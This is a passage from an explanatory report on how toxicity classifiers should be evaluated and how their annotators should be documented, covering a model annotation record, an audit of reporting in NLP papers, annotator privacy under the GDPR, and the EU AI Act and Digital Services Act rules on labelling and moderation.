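Researchers can run experiments on real users. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the number of advertisements they saw. Such measures, which platforms usually rely on, are a poor guide to whether users benefit. People may spend less time on a site because it has become dull, or because they are no longer drawn into arguments. A platform that judged classifiers by time spent could therefore reject the one its users would prefer.

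A better study could randomly assign similar discussion boards to the old or new classifier. Assigning individual users would work less well, because a post that one classifier removes also disappears for people assigned to the other. For a few months, the researchers would count successful appeals and, because many people never appeal, have community members check a random sample of both removed and remaining posts. They would also ask users how much abuse they had seen and whether they had avoided certain words for fear of losing a post.

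Some of the people most affected will have left the platform before the study begins, so the researchers should also try to reach former users. They should report results separately for people whose posts the classifier judges and people whom abusive posts target, because one Black user may accurately report that the classifier no longer removes their greetings while another accurately reports that the same classifier now lets through more slurs from strangers.

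## Recording who labelled the data, and what the law asks

Researchers who compare classifiers trained on labels from different annotator pools need to know who was in each pool. Some datasets offer only a phrase such as "diverse annotators", which could describe almost any group. Even an exact count of annotators can mislead if some labelled far more posts than others. Suppose a team reports that 60 of its 120 annotators were Black, but they labelled five posts each while the other 60 labelled 50 each. Black annotators then supplied 300 of the 3,300 labels, or 9%. If the team published only majority-vote gold labels, outsiders could not discover this imbalance.

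### What to publish

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed adding a data statement to each language dataset. This short description covers why the team chose the texts, which variety of the language they are in, and the backgrounds of the people who wrote and annotated them. An entry on language variety would have prompted the builders of the 2017 corpus to mention African American English before other researchers found the bias.

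*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions about labelling for five stages of a project, from wording the task to maintaining the finished dataset. A team using it states whose perspectives it favoured or screened out, what it paid annotators, how it turned individual answers into final labels, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

Díaz and colleagues also fill in the form for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets. Some of the answers are too vague to check. For example, the imaginary team selects people who have experienced online harassment and reports "decent representation among marginalized groups", leaving the breakdown to the dataset's files. None of the questions covers who wrote the categories or who could reject them, so a project that claims participatory design needs an extra entry for this.

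The table is a model record for another invented dataset, in which people judged posts from a university discussion board.

| What to publish | Entry | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90 people from a paid survey panel, 30 from two Black students' associations | Half the Black annotators came through student groups, so they may be unusually young and educated |
| Losses | 131 began; 4 left and 7 failed the quality checks (4 Black, 3 others) | Whether the checks removed one group more often |
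| Pool make-up | 60 Black, 60 not; 58 under 30, 41 aged 30–49, 21 older; 51 liberal, 37 moderate, 22 conservative, 10 declined to say | Which views are scarce |
| Pay | $12 each for a median of 45 minutes, or $16 an hour | Whether people had reason to rush |
| Instructions | "Would you want this post hidden from you?" Annotators gave their own view and saw the previous message; full text attached | The labels record opinions, so a minority answer is not a mistake |
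| Labels per post | 12 on each of 1,500 posts, 6 of them from Black annotators | Group figures for a single post are rough |
| Individual labels | All 18,000, each with a random ID and "Black" or "not Black" | Other teams can try a different aggregation rule |
| Aggregation | Share of "yes" answers in each group; no gold label | Nobody has outvoted the smaller opinion |
| Participants' decisions | The associations wrote the question and rejected two draft categories; the university had already fixed the posts and the licence | What the community could and could not change |
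| Upkeep | Next review in June 2027; annotators can withdraw labels from later versions | Whether the labels are still current |

A team that keeps notes as it works can fill in most of this in an afternoon. Reconstructing it after the annotators have left is much harder.

### What published papers leave out

Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked how often researchers report such details. They used a language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to extract information from 1,603 papers published at leading NLP venues between 2018 and 2025. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks, on subjects from translation to hate speech. The table gives the share of tasks for which a paper reported each detail. The overall figures for pay and demographics are calculated from the counts in the audit's appendix.

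| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where annotators came from | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Annotation guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Exact pay | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.0% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
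| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The two highest figures overstate how much papers reported. A paper that mentioned only "crowdworkers" counted as reporting where its annotators came from. For education, the researchers told the model to answer "yes" whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. That rule covers 855 of the 1,064 tasks in the education row, so many of those papers may have said nothing specific about schooling.

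The demographic figures are low partly because readers have little need to know annotators' politics for tasks such as checking translations. However, 543 of the tasks came from papers on subjective language and social meaning. These papers reported annotators' political orientation for fewer than 3% of the 543 tasks and gender for at most 30%, even assuming that every task with this information was in this group.

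Some rows are more reliable than others. The model's answers matched human-checked answers for 97% of tasks on age and gender, but for only 72% on guidelines. The researchers searched for papers that mentioned annotation in their titles or abstracts, and the teams behind such papers may be more careful than average. A paper may also leave out steps its team took, such as training annotators.

In 2022, the organisers of several of these venues introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which prompts authors to reflect on data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested its effect by scoring each task on the share of relevant details its paper reported. Average scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, took a modest step up in 2022 and then rose more slowly. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist immediately led to a substantial improvement.

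The checklist may still have helped. The test assumes that reporting would otherwise have kept improving at its earlier pace, and it estimates that pace from only four years. Another conference had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. But the result suggests that asking authors to reflect is not enough. A venue could instead require a completed record like the one above and have reviewers check it.

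The audit also found that papers on subjective language scored no better overall than other papers, though the comparison is a little harsh because the researchers expected them to report five extra demographic details. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less about those people than papers that created datasets did about their annotators, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to test a model for bias.

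Hate speech researchers do better than the field as a whole, but their records still have large gaps. More than half of the 135 datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues had no annotator demographics. Age and gender were each available for 33 datasets, and language for 32. Only seven gave annotators' previous experience with the subject, social media or online abuse, and only three gave their political leanings. Sap and colleagues found that beliefs predicted offensiveness ratings better than race did, so some of the least reported traits are among the most informative.

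### Protecting the annotators

A detailed record can make the people it describes identifiable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint passages from a 2023 paper by Haber and others as an example of comprehensive reporting. For that paper, fourteen people hired through the freelancing website Upwork labelled 15,000 comments for online attacks. The paper lists one annotator who identified as Minang, one as Javanese, one from Flores and one from Sumatra. An acquaintance who knew that a Minang freelancer had worked on the project could probably recognise that person's entry.

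The paper reports each trait separately, so the acquaintance would learn little else. But if the published labels included the same descriptions, the acquaintance could look up that person's judgements on about 3,200 comments. Someone who labelled posts from their own religious community as hateful might then face retaliation.

The risk grows quickly as a team publishes more traits together. The table assumes a pool of 120 annotators, each equally likely to have any combination of traits.

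| Traits published together | Possible combinations | Annotators with a unique combination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 age groups × 4 ethnic groups | 12 | practically none |
| Also 2 genders | 24 | about 1 |
| Also 3 political leanings | 72 | about 23 |
| Also whether a target of online abuse | 144 | about 52 |

Some groups in a real annotator pool are small, and their members are the most likely to have a unique combination of recorded traits. The people a project recruits to make its labels more diverse are therefore the easiest to identify.

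Many of these traits also have special protection under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, among other things. This special protection does not cover age or gender. A team recording a protected trait will usually need each annotator's explicit consent, unless another exception applies, such as the one for research. The GDPR still applies if the team replaces names with ID numbers that someone could link back to people.

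The simplest protection is to collect less personal data. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend demographic reporting for subjective tasks but warn against pressing researchers to gather sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe to hold. A team should ask about a trait only if it has reason to expect that the trait affects the labels, and it should let annotators decline to answer.

Grouped reporting protects people further. The model record describes the final pool one trait at a time, with no group smaller than ten. Its individual labels carry only a random ID and one of two broad groups, each with 60 members. The group is still data on ethnic origin, so in the EU the team would need a legal ground for using it. Grouped labels can also reveal a person's answer. If all six Black annotators on a post answered "no", anyone who knows that a particular Black student labelled that post also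 knows how that student answered.

Grouping prevents outsiders from studying combinations of traits, such as age and politics, which can matter more than either trait alone. Controlled access makes some of this research possible again. The team keeps the full data on its own server, and researchers apply to use it, promise not to identify anyone and take away only results. Alternatively, researchers send their code to the team, which runs it and returns the totals. Somebody has to handle these requests after the grant ends, so the budget should include that work.

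Annotators should know all this before they start. Díaz and colleagues recommend telling them how the team will store and publish their data, and ask teams to describe any way of withdrawing it later. A team should also explain that it can remove someone's labels from the next version of a dataset but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on labelling, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, an annotated copy of the amended provision, sets out what providers of these systems must do with their training and test data. They must:

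- manage annotation, labelling and aggregation in a way that suits the system's purpose
- set out their assumptions about what the data measures
- examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them
- use datasets that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

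None of these duties specifies who the annotators should be. The requirement to be representative applies to the data and concerns the people the system is intended to be used on. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications for "professional tone", a subjective label. If its annotators marked down a dialect, the company would have to look for that bias and deal with it. It could hire annotators who speak the dialect, but it could also rewrite its labelling instructions or drop the score.

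The phrase "free of errors" suits a label such as "written in French" better than one such as "professional". A company that collects opinions could state in its assumptions that a minority answer is not an error. It could also state there whose judgement the labels record, which many hate speech projects leave unclear.

Most of the classifiers in this field probably fall outside Article 10. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes hiring, education, law enforcement and migration control, but not the moderation of social media posts. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows.

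Even where Article 10 does apply, companies do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

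The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026. In general, a system already on the market when the rules take effect does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly.

Companies also lack detailed instructions. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

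The July amendments also added Article 4a, which already applies. It lets companies use protected personal data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but now extends to providers and users of other AI systems, which could include a platform's hate speech classifier. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January for a narrow scope and robust safeguards. The article does not require anyone to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

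Article 4a may help a company compare its annotators' labels by ethnicity, but is a poor basis for a public dataset. The company must first show that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. It may not pass the protected data to anyone else, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A team that wants outside researchers to check its group comparisons will therefore need another legal ground, such as explicit consent.

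### Voluntary codes and guidance elsewhere

Article 95 is the part of the AI Act that comes closest to the two remedies. Under the text adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Office and national governments are to encourage codes of conduct that may cover inclusive and diverse development teams and stakeholder participation in design. These codes are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. "Development teams" also need not include annotators, so a company could diversify its engineers and leave its annotator pool unchanged.

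The AI Act does not require diverse annotators, and no general law elsewhere appears to. The best-known official guidance in the United States is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that diverse teams inform decisions about risk, that organisations consult affected communities where necessary, and that the participants in human evaluations represent the relevant population. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so a team should check the current version before relying on it.

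The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant than the AI Act to someone whose greeting a platform removes. It requires all but the smallest platforms to report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language but need not do so by dialect, so a low error rate for English could hide a much higher one for African American English.
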